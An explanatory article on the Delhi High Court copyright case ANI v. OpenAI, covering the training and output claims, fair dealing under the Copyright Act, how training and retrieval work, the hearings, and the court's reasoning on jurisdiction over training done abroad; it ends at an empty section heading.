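# ANI v. OpenAI, the Delhi High Court case on copyright and AI training

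## The dispute and the law it turns on

*ANI v. OpenAI* is a copyright suit in the Delhi High Court. In November 2024, Asian News International (ANI), a large Indian news agency, sued OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. ANI was the first Indian media organisation to take OpenAI to court. It alleges that OpenAI copied its articles without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's answers reproduce those articles.

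On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused ANI's request for an interim injunction, a court order that would have restrained OpenAI until the suit was decided. His 135-page judgment, *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), favours OpenAI on both of ANI's complaints. He held that Indian copyright law permitted OpenAI to store ANI's articles for training, and that the ChatGPT answers ANI put forward did not copy enough of its wording to infringe. ANI won on jurisdiction. The judge held that an Indian court can hear the case, and he rejected the argument that Indian copyright law cannot reach training on American servers. All of these findings are prima facie, meaning they are provisional views reached before a trial has tested the evidence.

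ANI has appealed the ruling to a Division Bench, two High Court judges who hear appeals from a single judge of the same court. On 15 September 2026 the Bench told OpenAI to respond and listed the next hearing for 5 December, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). OpenAI also objects to part of the ruling, and in a filing of 21 November it asked the court to hold that Indian copyright law does not extend to training done abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas* (2026).

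### The parties and the two claims

ANI is mostly a wholesaler of news. According to *ANI Media Pvt Ltd V. OpenAI OPCO LLC* (2025), a case summary by the law firm CMS that has since been updated, the agency has more than 100 bureaus in India and abroad. It sells edited feeds and customised programmes to television channels, audio clips to radio stations, and wire copy to newspapers, magazines and websites. Subscribers get a non-exclusive licence that lets them publish ANI's material commercially but not syndicate it. ANI also publishes free articles on its own website and runs a YouTube channel and social media accounts, all of which earn more advertising revenue when traffic rises. Because of this business model, the same ANI text can appear on many websites when ANI controls only its own, a fact that matters throughout the case.

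OpenAI sells access to large language models, programs that take a sequence of words and compute how likely each possible next word is. Anyone can use ChatGPT for free, and a monthly subscription adds features. Businesses can buy an enterprise version, and software developers pay to build the models into their own products. Some people use ChatGPT to get news, though none of these products is a news wire. The parties dispute how far that use makes ChatGPT a competitor of ANI.

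The judgment divides ANI's complaint in two. The training claim is that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying and storing ANI's articles to train its models. The output claim is that ChatGPT reproduces ANI's articles in its answers.

Either claim could succeed without the other. Suppose OpenAI trained a model on a million ANI reports and the model never repeated a sentence from any of them. ANI would have no output claim, but its training claim would be unaffected, because the copying took place before anyone used the model. Now suppose a chatbot was never trained on ANI's work but looks up an ANI report online and pastes most of it into an answer. ANI would then have an output claim but no training claim.

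The two claims also require different proof. A judge can test the output claim by comparing an article with ChatGPT's answer. The training claim concerns files on OpenAI's servers that the public cannot see, so it depends heavily on what OpenAI admits and on how such models generally work. OpenAI's main reply to the output claim is that ChatGPT's answers do not reproduce ANI's expression. On the training claim, it admits at least temporary storage but argues that the law allows it.

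On the first day of the suit, the court framed four issues: whether storing the articles for training infringes copyright, whether using them to generate answers infringes, whether section 52 of the Copyright Act excuses OpenAI, and whether Indian courts have jurisdiction. The judge addressed jurisdiction first, then the use of articles to generate answers. He then decided storage and the section 52 defence together because of the Act's structure.

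### Sections 14, 51 and 52 of the Copyright Act

The governing statute is the Copyright Act, 1957, whose most recent relevant amendment was in 2012. Under section 14, only the owner of copyright in a literary work, which includes a news report, may reproduce the work or any substantial part of it, communicate it to the public, or license someone else to do so. Since an amendment of 1994, reproducing a work has included "the storing of it in any medium by electronic means". Those words are important to ANI because without them OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that a file on a server, which no one ever opens, is not a reproduction.

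Copyright covers a work's expression, not its facts or ideas. If the Union Cabinet approves a metro line, any newspaper or chatbot may repeat that fact, and ANI can own only the way its reporter told it. Infringement therefore requires substantial reproduction, which means copying enough of a work's expression.

Under section 51, a person infringes copyright by doing, without a licence, anything that section 14 reserves to the owner. The person's purpose makes no difference at this stage, and neither does the owner's decision to let people read the work for free. OpenAI did not dispute that copyright protects articles on a free public website.

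Section 52 lists acts that "shall not constitute an infringement of copyright". Many are narrow. For example, a teacher may reproduce a work in the course of instruction, and a non-commercial public library may keep an electronic copy of a work for preservation if it already holds the work in non-digital form. The owner's rights in section 14 are "subject to the provisions of this Act", so a defendant can admit to copying that section 14 would otherwise forbid and still win if section 52 covers it. The judge therefore could not decide the storage issue in isolation, because storage that section 14 reserves to ANI might still be lawful under section 52.

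OpenAI relies on a single clause, section 52(1)(a), which protects "a fair dealing with any work" other than a computer programme, provided that the dealing is for one of these purposes:

- "private or personal use, including research";
- "criticism or review", whether of that work or of another;
- "the reporting of current events and current affairs".

An explanation Parliament added in 2012 extends the clause to storing a work electronically for the same purposes. OpenAI's defence is that training a model is private use, which includes research. It does not claim to be criticising or reporting.

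Fair dealing, then, is a use that Indian law permits without a licence if it serves a purpose listed in the statute and is also fair. A defendant has to clear both hurdles. Fair use, the corresponding defence in the United States, has only one. The American statute mentions criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research, but as examples, and a court may excuse a use that resembles none of them. It decides by weighing four factors:

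1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

An American judge can apply these factors directly to AI training. Justice Bansal first had to decide whether training is covered by a phrase about private use and research, in a clause that Parliament last revised a decade before ChatGPT existed. If it is not covered, the defence fails even if the use is fair.

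The two terms are easy to confuse. When the court framed the issues in November 2024, it asked whether OpenAI's conduct was "fair use", and the judgment directs the reader to substitute "fair dealing". ANI has made the distinction central to its appeal. *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* (Srivastava, 2026) reports ANI's argument that section 52 is a closed list, and that reading commercial exploitation at scale into the private-use clause would widen what Parliament wrote. Judges have less room to interpret the list of purposes than the word "fair", which the Act does not define. Indian courts have applied various tests of fairness, and some have borrowed from the American factors.

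### What an applicant for an interim injunction must show

An interim injunction is meant to prevent harm while a suit is being decided, which can take years in a copyright case. ANI asked for one to stop OpenAI from storing, publishing, reproducing or otherwise using its works. In the suit, ANI also seeks an order disabling ChatGPT's access to the material ANI publishes. According to CMS, that request is still pending.

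An applicant for such an injunction must establish three things. First, it must have a prima facie case, meaning that on the material so far it appears to have a right that the other side is violating. Second, the balance of convenience must favour it, meaning that refusing the injunction would cause more harm than granting it. Third, it must face irreparable injury, which is loss that money awarded after the trial could not make good. Justice Bansal treated the public interest as a fourth factor and considered it especially important in intellectual property cases.

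Under this test, a court can refuse an injunction even to a plaintiff with a good claim if damages awarded later would compensate it adequately. In July, the judge found against ANI on all three requirements.

The July ruling did not decide the suit. The judge heard lawyers and read documents, but no witness was cross-examined. Adarsh Ramanujan, one of two amici curiae (neutral experts appointed to assist the court), told the judge that only a trial could settle several technical questions, including whether OpenAI's models retain the full text of their training data. The judge ends the judgment by stating that its observations have no bearing on the final outcome of the suit. Short summaries tend to obscure this. *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI's Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026), a notice from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, opens with the finding that the training use "did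 not amount to copyright infringement" and explains only in its second paragraph that the ruling does not determine the case. ANI may still win at trial with better evidence.

### How a news report becomes training data

Before turning to the law, the Delhi High Court explained how a language model works, relying on the parties, the amici and general knowledge. To illustrate, suppose that in 2023 ANI published a report on its free website that began, "The Union Cabinet on Friday approved a new metro line."

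**Scraping.** A program called a crawler visits the page and downloads the text. The report may also arrive indirectly, because developers take much of their web text from ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of crawled pages. Website owners can signal that they do not want crawlers on their sites. If ANI's report is collected, it joins "raw data" that runs to hundreds of billions of words and also includes books, blog posts and licensed material. This is the first copy, and legally the clearest, because it stores the whole report electronically in ANI's own words. OpenAI admits to storing text this way, at least temporarily, and deleting the file after training would not change the fact that OpenAI had made it.

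Automated tools then filter the documents. Some score each document for usefulness and reliability, often by comparing it with trusted sources such as books and reputable websites, and others remove toxic or harmful text. An edited news report should do well on such tests. In principle, filtering needs only the existing copy of a document, but ANI argued that OpenAI could not have filtered ANI's articles without storing them.

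Software cuts the surviving text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. ANI's sentence becomes a row of about ten numbers. Since the order stays the same, anyone with the list of tokens and their numbers can turn the row back into the sentence. The tokenised report therefore seems to be the same text in a different notation, but the parties disagree on whether the law should count it as a further copy.

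In a step called embedding, the model matches each token with a vector, a list of numbers that represents something of its meaning. "Metro" and "railway" end up with similar vectors. ANI described the stored vectors as an adapted version of its work, while OpenAI compared them to a dictionary. OpenAI's comparison is better for the vectors alone, because the model uses the same entry for "metro" in every text, and that entry belongs to no particular article. The comparison does not establish what the rest of the model retains.

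Training then teaches the model to predict the next word. The model receives part of the sentence, "The Union Cabinet on Friday approved a new", with the rest hidden, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It might give "policy" 5% and "metro" 1%. The training software compares this with what ANI wrote and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make "metro" slightly more probable next time. It repeats this across the whole body of text. Each comparison requires the original wording, so this stage uses the stored copy repeatedly.

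Training produces a very large set of parameters rather than a stored collection of articles. Most individual reports probably have only a slight effect on those parameters. But a model can memorise some passages, meaning that it retains them closely enough to repeat them word for word or nearly so, and this is more likely for passages that appear on many websites. That is a concern for ANI, because subscribers across the Indian press republish its reports. The most contested factual question in the case is whether the trained model holds copies of ANI's articles in this sense.

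**Fine-tuning.** The developers train the model further on instructions paired with correct responses, so that it will answer questions, summarise, translate or write code when asked. They also adjust it to give more useful answers and avoid harmful ones. This material need not include ANI's metro report, in which case fine-tuning makes no new copy of it.

Finally, a user types a question, called the prompt. The model computes probabilities for the next token, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because sampling involves chance, identical prompts can produce different answers. This step creates another copy of ANI's report only if the answer repeats enough of its wording, which is the subject of the output claim.

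### How ChatGPT can use an article published after training

Training stops at a cut-off date. If ANI had published the metro report a week later, the model's parameters would not reflect it, but ChatGPT might still describe it accurately through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and draws on them as well as on what the model learned in training.

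Suppose a user asks what the Cabinet has decided about the metro. A search component uses the prompt to look for relevant pages and fetches the text of ANI's report. The system gives the model that text along with the question. The model then predicts one token after another as usual, but the probabilities now depend on ANI's report as well as the user's words. The answer often includes a link to the source.

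Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) involves copying that is separate from training. To work from an ANI report, the system has to hold the report's text at least while it composes the answer, and the answer becomes a second copy if it stays close to ANI's phrasing. If OpenAI deleted every ANI article from its training data, RAG would work as before, as long as the search component could still access ANI's site.

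This creates a problem of proof for anyone who complains about ChatGPT's answers. When an answer resembles an article, the model may have memorised the article or the search component may have just fetched it, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the wording alone. If the article was published after the training cut-off, training cannot explain the resemblance, and Justice Bansal inferred that ChatGPT uses RAG whenever it refers to information on which it was not trained. His judgment makes the distinction harder to follow because it uses "LLM" and "ChatGPT" interchangeably and mentions the search function separately only in places. ChatGPT is a service built around the trained model, and it can show a user an article that the model has never processed before.

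## From the filing of the suit to the reserved judgment

Before it sued, ANI offered to license its video, photographs and news text to OpenAI for 7.5 million US dollars, according to the Delhi High Court's judgment. It made the offer in a letter of 3 October 2024, and OpenAI did not accept. The Leaflet reports that ANI's counsel, Sidhant Kumar, later argued that the refusal showed a deliberate disregard for copyright. OpenAI used the same letter to argue that money could compensate ANI for any loss.

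ANI filed the suit on 18 November 2024, according to NDTV's *ANI Sues ChatGPT Maker OpenAI Over Copyright, Fake Rahul Gandhi Attribution*. Justice Bansal first heard it the next day.

### The orders ANI wanted and the October 2024 block

ANI wanted protection at once. The judge quoted its application in his first order, *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024). It sought two interim orders ex parte, meaning without waiting for OpenAI's reply:

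- an order restraining OpenAI from storing, publishing, reproducing or in any manner using ANI's works, including through ChatGPT;
- an order that OpenAI disable ChatGPT's access to ANI's works "published anywhere by the Plaintiff or its subscribers".

Because the request to disable access also covered ANI's reports on its subscribers' sites, it was far wider than a ban on visiting one website. To comply, OpenAI would have had to identify ANI's reports on the sites of newspapers and broadcasters across India, some of which may be willing to let ChatGPT access them. ANI had a reason to ask for this, since an order limited to its own site would have left OpenAI free to collect the same reports from subscribers' sites.

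OpenAI's lawyers, led by the senior advocate Amit Sibal, were in court that day and objected that the court had no jurisdiction. The judge gave OpenAI four weeks to answer the application and granted neither order. NDTV reports that he cited the complexity of the case.

Sibal also told the judge, without conceding any of ANI's claims, that OpenAI had put ANI's web domain on a blocklist in October 2024 to exclude it from future training. The judge took the statement on record, which means he noted it but did not necessarily check it.

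The block does not affect articles that OpenAI collected before October 2024, or models it had already trained on them. It also covers only ANI's own site. Kumar objected at the first hearing that other websites often carry a news wire's stories, according to The New Indian's *Delhi High Court summons OpenAI in ANI's copyright violation suit*. During later arguments, OpenAI said it had also blocked ANI's site from ChatGPT's search function, which would stop retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) from fetching pages there.

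Even with these limits, the block weakened ANI's case for immediate relief. According to CMS, the court observed that immediate harm was not evident because OpenAI had removed ANI's content from its crawlers. OpenAI was under no injunction during the arguments.

ANI also seeks damages and permanent orders at the end of the suit. The judge dismissed the whole interim application in July 2026, so ANI could now win its request to disable ChatGPT's access only after a trial.

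ANI separately applied for discovery, an order that would require OpenAI to produce documents. The two sides were still exchanging papers on that application in February 2025, and it was still on the court's list when the judge reserved judgment in March 2026. ANI therefore seems to have argued the training claim without the internal records it had asked for, which is a real handicap because OpenAI holds them.

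### The four issues and the two amici

Both sides told Justice Bansal that he had no Indian precedent to follow, and Sibal added that similar cases abroad had not yet produced an authoritative ruling. The judge set out his own questions on the first day, before OpenAI had filed a defence. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Does OpenAI infringe ANI's copyright by storing its data, which is "in the nature of news", to train ChatGPT?
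2. Does OpenAI infringe ANI's copyright by using its copyrighted data to generate responses for users?
3. Does OpenAI's use of that data qualify as "fair use" under section 52 of the Copyright Act?
4. Do Indian courts have jurisdiction, given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States?

The Copyright Act has no rule about training a model, but section 14 already covers storage. By asking about storage, the judge tied ANI's complaint about training to that section. The judge introduced the list in the order as "some of the key issues", which leaves room for others at trial.

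He also appointed two amici curiae to help him, the advocate Adarsh Ramanujan and Arul George Scaria, a professor of law at the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru. The court gave both the full case papers and asked each for a written note. By January 2025 they broadly agreed that the four issues captured the dispute, but they disagreed on the answers. For example, Ramanujan supported ANI's position on whether Indian copyright law reaches training done abroad, while Scaria supported OpenAI's.

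### The interview that never took place

One of ANI's complaints falls outside the four issues. ANI says that ChatGPT's answers contain made-up news attributed to ANI. In court, it cited an answer describing an interview that Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party, had supposedly given to ANI. ANI says the interview never took place. The agency argues that such answers damage its reputation and spread misinformation.

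OpenAI replied that such "hallucinations", false statements that a model produces because they plausibly continue the text, are a known limitation of the technology. CMS reports that OpenAI also said the hallucinations had done no actual harm to ANI's reputation.

That reply would matter in a defamation claim, but the issues concern only copyright and jurisdiction. Copyright suits this complaint poorly, because if ChatGPT makes up an interview, ANI never published one for it to copy. The interim orders would not have solved the problem either, since a chatbot with no access to ANI's articles can still invent one.

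ANI cited *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, an American case in which publishers had sued another AI company. It told the judge that the American court had treated invented articles falsely attributed to publishers as a classic case of passing off, which means misleading the public into believing that one business's product comes from another. Justice Bansal discussed *Cohere* only for what it held about copying and made no finding on false attribution. If ANI wants a ruling on the Gandhi interview, it will probably have to persuade the court to frame a further issue.

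### Six intervenors, confined to questions of law

Between January and April 2025, six other organisations applied to be intervenors, outside bodies that the court allows to make arguments in a case. The judgment describes three as broadly supporting ANI and three as broadly supporting OpenAI. The dates below are when the court formally took up each application.

| Intervenor | What it is | Side | Date (2025) |
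|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of Indian Publishers | National body of the publishing industry | ANI | 10 January |
| Digital News Publishers Association | Association of digital news platforms | ANI | 28 January |
| Indian Music Industry | Body representing record companies | ANI | 17 February |
| Flux Labs AI | Start-up that uses generative AI | OpenAI | 21 February |
| IGAP | Think tank on law, policy and technology | OpenAI | 21 February |
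| Broadband India Forum | Policy forum and think tank | OpenAI | 29 April |

Several applicants had their own commercial interests in the case. *Top Media Houses Join Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Agrawal, 2025) reported that the digital arms of the Hindustan Times, Indian Express and NDTV groups applied to intervene alongside the Digital News Publishers Association. The record labels Super Cassettes and Saregama joined the Indian Music Industry's application. ANI did not oppose the applications by the publishers or the news association, but OpenAI objected that the Federation of Indian Publishers had not filed a resolution authorising it to intervene.

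Admitting intervenors risked widening a dispute about one agency's articles to cover books, songs and newspapers across India. According to the Delhi High Court's order of 28 January 2025, the judge warned that any intervenors he admitted could not enlarge the suit and would have to keep to its legal issues. On 4 July 2025 he allowed all six applications to intervene on those terms, limiting the intervenors to the legal issues he had framed in November 2024.

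A record label could argue that storing a work for training counts as reproducing it, since that depends on what the Act means. It could not ask the judge to find that OpenAI had copied the label's songs, or seek compensation for them. At a hearing that July, the judge asked how an intervenor could file an affidavit, according to LawChakra's *Delhi High Court on ANI vs OpenAI*. An affidavit is a sworn statement of fact, and it was up to ANI and OpenAI to prove the facts.

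*Delhi High Court Hears ANI vs OpenAI Copyright Case* (2025) reports that on 18 August 2025 counsel for the Digital News Publishers Association warned the judge about the survival of the news industry. The warning sounds more like a prediction about the market than a reading of the statute, although a judge may consider market harm when deciding whether a use is fair.

### Twenty-one dates of argument, or thirty-two hearings

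Arguments ran for 13 months. The judgment lists 21 dates:

- **2025:** 21 February; 10, 18 and 28 March; 2, 22 and 29 April; 4, 23 and 30 July; 5 and 18 August; 12 and 23 September; 17 October; 7 and 21 November.
- **2026:** 23 January; 20 February; 20 and 27 March.

The hearings took up only part of the day. The judge usually listed the case for 2:30 or 3 p.m., and on 10 March 2025 Kumar spoke for about thirty minutes, according to the court's order of that date.

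The two amici spoke first, giving the judge neutral accounts of the law before either side argued. Scaria opened on 21 February 2025 and Ramanujan finished on 10 March, when ANI began. OpenAI completed its arguments on 29 April. The judge scheduled ANI's rejoinder, its reply to OpenAI, for 16 May, but ANI presented it on 4 July. The intervenors' arguments took up much of the period from July to November. Broadband India Forum finished on 7 November, according to the court's record of that day.

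In November 2024 the judge excused ANI from the mediation that normally comes before a commercial suit, because it was seeking urgent relief. But by July 2025, according to LawChakra, he was saying that there was "no urgency here" and that the issue was largely academic.

The delay also gave the lawyers more foreign law to argue about. On 11 November 2025, for instance, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics, and ANI was able to cite that decision before the hearings closed.

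CMS counts 32 hearings, all before Justice Bansal, and a Hindi-language report in The CSR Journal also gives 32, counting from November 2024. The likeliest explanation for the gap is that the judgment lists only days of argument, while the higher figure includes other occasions when the case came before the court. Orders from at least eight such occasions exist:

- Justice Bansal dealt with the case on 19 November 2024 and on 28 January, 17 February and 17 April 2025. On the last of these dates he postponed the hearing because Sibal was unavailable.
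- A Joint Registrar, a judicial officer who handles filings and other routine steps, dealt with it on 10 January, 31 January, 27 February and 21 May 2025.

That brings the total to 29. If the court also took up the case on the date fixed in May for ANI's rejoinder, the total is 30, which still leaves two unexplained. If CMS is right that all 32 were before Justice Bansal, the Joint Registrar's four do not count and more are unexplained. The best figure for the time the judge spent hearing argument is 21.

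### Judgment reserved on 27 March 2026

The amici, who had spoken first, also spoke last, finishing their closing arguments on Friday, 27 March 2026. The Delhi High Court's order of that day reads, "Accordingly, judgment is reserved." Bar and Bench's *Can OpenAI use copyrighted data to train ChatGPT?* reported the same words from the courtroom, and the first page of the judgment gives the same date.

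A judge who reserves judgment ends the oral hearing, takes time to write the decision, and pronounces it later. Reserving judgment does not indicate who will win, and it gives the applicant no temporary protection. ANI had no injunction during the arguments, so it still had none while it waited for the decision.

Justice Bansal gave Scaria and Sibal one week to file notes on their arguments that day, and Scaria's concluding submissions are dated 2 April 2026. These late filings may be why some accounts put the reservation in April. Bansal delivered his judgment on 24 July, almost four months after the last hearing.

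## Whether Indian law reaches training done on servers abroad

Justice Bansal dealt with jurisdiction first because a court without it cannot decide anything else. The issue he had framed contains two questions.

The case raises two separate questions about territory. The first is whether the Delhi High Court may hear the suit, and the second is whether India's Copyright Act applies to copying done in the United States. A court can have power over a company even when the law the plaintiff relies on does not cover what the company did. For example, if a British publisher with an office in Delhi printed an Indian author's novel without permission, but only in London, a Delhi court could summon the publisher because of its office, yet the printing might be a matter for British copyright law alone. ANI won on both questions, but its position is much more secure on whether the court may hear the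 suit.

### The court's power to hear the suit

Under section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure, 1908, a plaintiff may sue where the defendant lives or does business, or where at least part of the cause of action (the facts that give a right to sue) arose. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act also lets copyright owners sue where they themselves live or do business, whatever the Code provides. Parliament did not want the distance to a court to deter owners from suing, as the Supreme Court explained in *Indian Performing Rights Society v. Sanjay Dalia* (2015), which Justice S. Ravindra Bhat quotes in *Blueberry Books & Ors. vs Google India Pvt. Ltd & Ors* (2016). ANI has its registered office and main place of business in Delhi, which OpenAI did not dispute, so section 62(2) was satisfied.

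The judge found a second basis in section 20. OpenAI accepted that it offers its services to users across India, including Delhi, and ANI pointed to the subscription fees OpenAI collects from them. The answers ANI complained of also appeared in Delhi, where ANI had typed the prompts.

Two of the intervenors on ANI's side, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry, also relied on *Banyan Tree Holding v. A. Murali Krishna Reddy* (2009). The test in that case is whether a website's operator has deliberately sought business in the place where the plaintiff sues. Amit Sibal, for OpenAI, replied that the test could not give an Indian court jurisdiction over events abroad. The judge reached his conclusion without using it.

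WebJosh's *OpenAI cites US roots to dodge India courts*, a repost of a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI's court filings also cited its usage terms, under which disputes go only to San Francisco, and said that OpenAI "does not maintain any servers or data centres" in India. In court, Sibal responded to the output claim by arguing that anyone who uses ChatGPT accepts these terms, and that ANI had used ChatGPT to obtain its examples. ANI answered that infringement does not depend on any contract between OpenAI and its users, and that a contract cannot waive the remedies in section 62.

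Justice Bansal upheld jurisdiction without discussing the San Francisco clause. The clause would have been a weak defense against the training claim, because OpenAI could copy ANI's website whether or not ANI had opened a ChatGPT account.

Both amici agreed that the court could hear the suit, but they disagreed on how far the owner's rights extend. Section 62(2) does not settle that question, because it only identifies the courts in which an owner may sue.

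### OpenAI's territorial argument

OpenAI treated the training claim and the output claim as separate causes of action, and argued that ANI had to establish jurisdiction for each. In its view, showing an answer to a user in Delhi might give an Indian court jurisdiction over the output claim, but not over the training claim. OpenAI said that its models are trained, and the training data stored, outside India. Under section 1(2), the Copyright Act extends to the whole of India, and OpenAI argued that Parliament never meant it to apply beyond the country.

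Arul George Scaria agreed with OpenAI on this point. In his view, the whole training process takes place abroad, and collecting data from India does not bring it under the Indian Act. Adarsh Ramanujan wanted the court to look at the process as a whole. He argued that OpenAI has to access an article in India and transmit it out of the country before storing it overseas, so part of what ANI complains of happens in India.

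The disagreement is about which act infringes copyright. When a crawler collects ANI's report on the metro line, it requests the page from ANI's website, the website sends back the text, and a computer in the United States saves it. Under section 14, the saving needs the owner's permission. In India, a public website responds to a request, as it does for every reader. If opening a free web page infringes nothing, the steps Ramanujan places in India do occur there but are lawful, and the only step that needs ANI's permission happens abroad.

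Ramanujan's approach has some merit, however. Sending and receiving a file are parts of a single download, and the developer in America initiates both. A court could reasonably decline to treat the download as taking place only in the country where the file arrives, especially when the developer chooses that country.

### A chain of events that begins in India

Justice Bansal sided with Ramanujan. He accepted that the Act has no force outside India, but described storage on American servers as "a terminal step in the chain of events" that begins when someone accesses the works from India and transmits them abroad. He held that nothing in the Act required him to consider that last step in isolation.

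He held that, on a first view, he could not say that applying the Act to this training would be extraterritorial, because the events had begun in India. He did not hold that Indian copyright law applies in the United States.

He gave two further reasons. The first was that if OpenAI were right, infringers could evade Indian law by moving the last step to a server abroad. That is a serious concern with a business that could as easily store its files in Mumbai. It applies less to OpenAI, an American company with ordinary reasons to train in America. But the judge was interpreting a rule for everyone, and it would be hard to apply if it depended on a developer's motives.

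The second was that training and output belong together. He reasoned that ANI's output claim is based on the training of the model and that the output appears in Delhi, so he was "not inclined to separate the two causes of action". This is the weakest part of his reasoning, because his own later findings undercut it. *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), an analysis of the ruling by the law firm AZB & Partners, notes that the models' training cut-off dates, April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o, came before ANI published the articles in its examples. The judge therefore thought ChatGPT had probably found those articles by searching. If so, the answers he used to connect the training to Delhi did not come from training on the articles they resembled.

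A defender of the ruling could reply that courts usually decide jurisdiction on what a plaintiff alleges, before they know whether the allegations are true. ANI alleged that its articles were used in training and then reappeared in answers. That justifies hearing the two claims in one suit, but it does not show that one country's law governs both.

The first step in the chain is also untested. In his discussion of this issue, the judge cites no evidence of where ANI's web servers are or how its articles reached OpenAI. If OpenAI downloaded some ANI reports in the United States from an archive such as Common Crawl, someone else had taken them out of India, and OpenAI's own copying of those reports took place entirely in the United States. A trial could establish how often that happened.

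### What *Blueberry Books* and *Neetu Singh* support

The judge cited two earlier decisions of his own court. In *Blueberry Books*, a Delhi publisher of children's stories discovered in February 2012 that several app stores offered an app called "Story Time for Kids" that contained four of its stories. It sued several companies, including Amazon. Amazon replied that its app store served only customers in the United States, where it had recorded 33 downloads worth about $25, and that none of this infringed copyright in India. A single judge agreed and removed Amazon from the suit.

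On appeal, a Division Bench restored Amazon to the suit. It held that the court had jurisdiction because Amazon did business in India and the publisher did business in Delhi. As Bhat explains, the alternatives in section 20 do not require the infringement to have happened within the court's area. The ruling is strong authority on the first question, whether the Delhi court may hear ANI's suit.

On the second question, the Bench called it "undeniable" that the Copyright Act applies territorially. But it kept Amazon in the suit, because the argument that the Act did not cover American downloads rested on Amazon's own untested account of the facts, and accepting that account early would have denied the publisher a trial. The Bench thus postponed the defence, although AZB & Partners describe the decision as rejecting a defence similar to OpenAI's.

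ANI's case also lacks the factual dispute that justified the postponement in Amazon's case. OpenAI told the court that both sides agreed on where the training took place. The remaining question is mostly one of law, and *Blueberry Books* does not answer it. The ruling is inconsistent about which side relied on *Blueberry Books*. In recording the arguments, the judge lists it among Scaria's authorities and notes that OpenAI considered it misplaced, but in his analysis he says OpenAI relied on it. Either side had reason to cite it, since the outcome helps ANI and the remark about territory helps OpenAI.

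The other decision is the Delhi High Court's *Neetu Singh & Anr. v. Telegram FZ LLC & Ors* (2022). Neetu Singh writes books and gives lectures for candidates in Indian competitive examinations. Users of the messaging service Telegram were distributing her books and videos through its channels, sometimes for a fee. When Telegram blocked these channels, they quickly reappeared under slightly different names. Singh asked the court to make Telegram reveal who ran them. Telegram, for which Sibal also appeared, objected that it kept this information in Singapore, whose privacy law forbade disclosure.

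Justice Prathiba M. Singh ordered disclosure, holding that Telegram could not escape Indian court orders by placing its servers abroad. She said that "conventional concepts of territoriality cannot be strictly applied" in an age of cloud computing. Justice Bansal considered her reasoning "fully applicable" to OpenAI.

The facts of *Neetu Singh* do not closely match ANI's training claim. Neetu Singh's works were circulating among students in India, and the judge thought the people distributing them were probably in India too. Telegram did not contest her copyright. The dispute was over records that would identify the infringers, and only those records were abroad. In ANI's training claim, the alleged infringement itself is abroad. OpenAI raised this objection at the hearings. Justice Bansal acknowledged that the material in *Neetu Singh* had circulated within the court's jurisdiction, but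 he did not explain why the difference was unimportant.

One passage in *Neetu Singh* comes closer to his chain of events. It treats the devices in India from which a transmission originates as relevant under Indian law, even if other devices are abroad. But those devices belonged to people sending out pirated lectures, whereas the device that sends ANI's articles to a crawler belongs to ANI or its hosting company and works as ANI set it up to.

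The concern about leaving owners without a remedy was also stronger in the earlier case. Without the infringers' names, Neetu Singh could not have claimed damages from anyone, whereas ANI knows whom to sue. The Delhi High Court observed in *Neetu Singh* that other members of the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, protect Indian works without registration. The United States is a member, so ANI could in principle sue there over copying done there, although it would face American legal costs and the fair use defence.

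The two precedents firmly support the court's power over OpenAI. On whether the Act applies to training in America, they provide a reason to wait for trial and show judges' general impatience with arguments about server locations. The chain-of-events reasoning is largely Justice Bansal's own.

### The training claim that Getty Images dropped

Scaria supported his view with a British case, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in which the photo licensing company Getty sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He told the Delhi court that Getty had not pressed its training claim because the training took place outside the United Kingdom. Justice Bansal recorded the point but did not discuss it when he decided the issue.

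The High Court in London gave its main judgment on 4 November 2025. By then, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and had abandoned its training claim. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* adds that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith required her later order to record that Getty had withdrawn the claim at the end of the proceedings and that the court had not decided it. So no British court ruled that training abroad falls outside British copyright law. The case helps OpenAI only in that Getty's withdrawal suggests a well-funded claimant saw little hope in arguing that the law covers such training.

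Getty then tried to reach the foreign training indirectly. British law also prohibits importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in the UK. Getty argued that the trained model was such an article (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). The judge disagreed, reasoning that a model which never contains or stores copies of the works is not an infringing copy, even if its makers used infringing copies to train it (passage reproduced in *copyright infringement and ai insights from stability ai v getty*, 2025).

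The judge allowed Getty to appeal on whether a model is an infringing copy, a question she thought had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal cannot decide whether British law covers training abroad, because Getty gave up the training claim before judgment.

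If the Delhi ruling on territory were overturned, ANI might turn to the import argument, since the Indian Act also has a concept of "infringing copy" that covers copies made or imported in breach of the Act. ANI would have to show both that the model contains copies of its articles and that OpenAI had brought the model, or something equivalent, into India. Getty's complaint was about a model that its maker had distributed in the UK, whereas OpenAI says it has no servers in India, and ChatGPT users there receive answers over the internet without receiving the model.

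### OpenAI's filing of 21 November 2026

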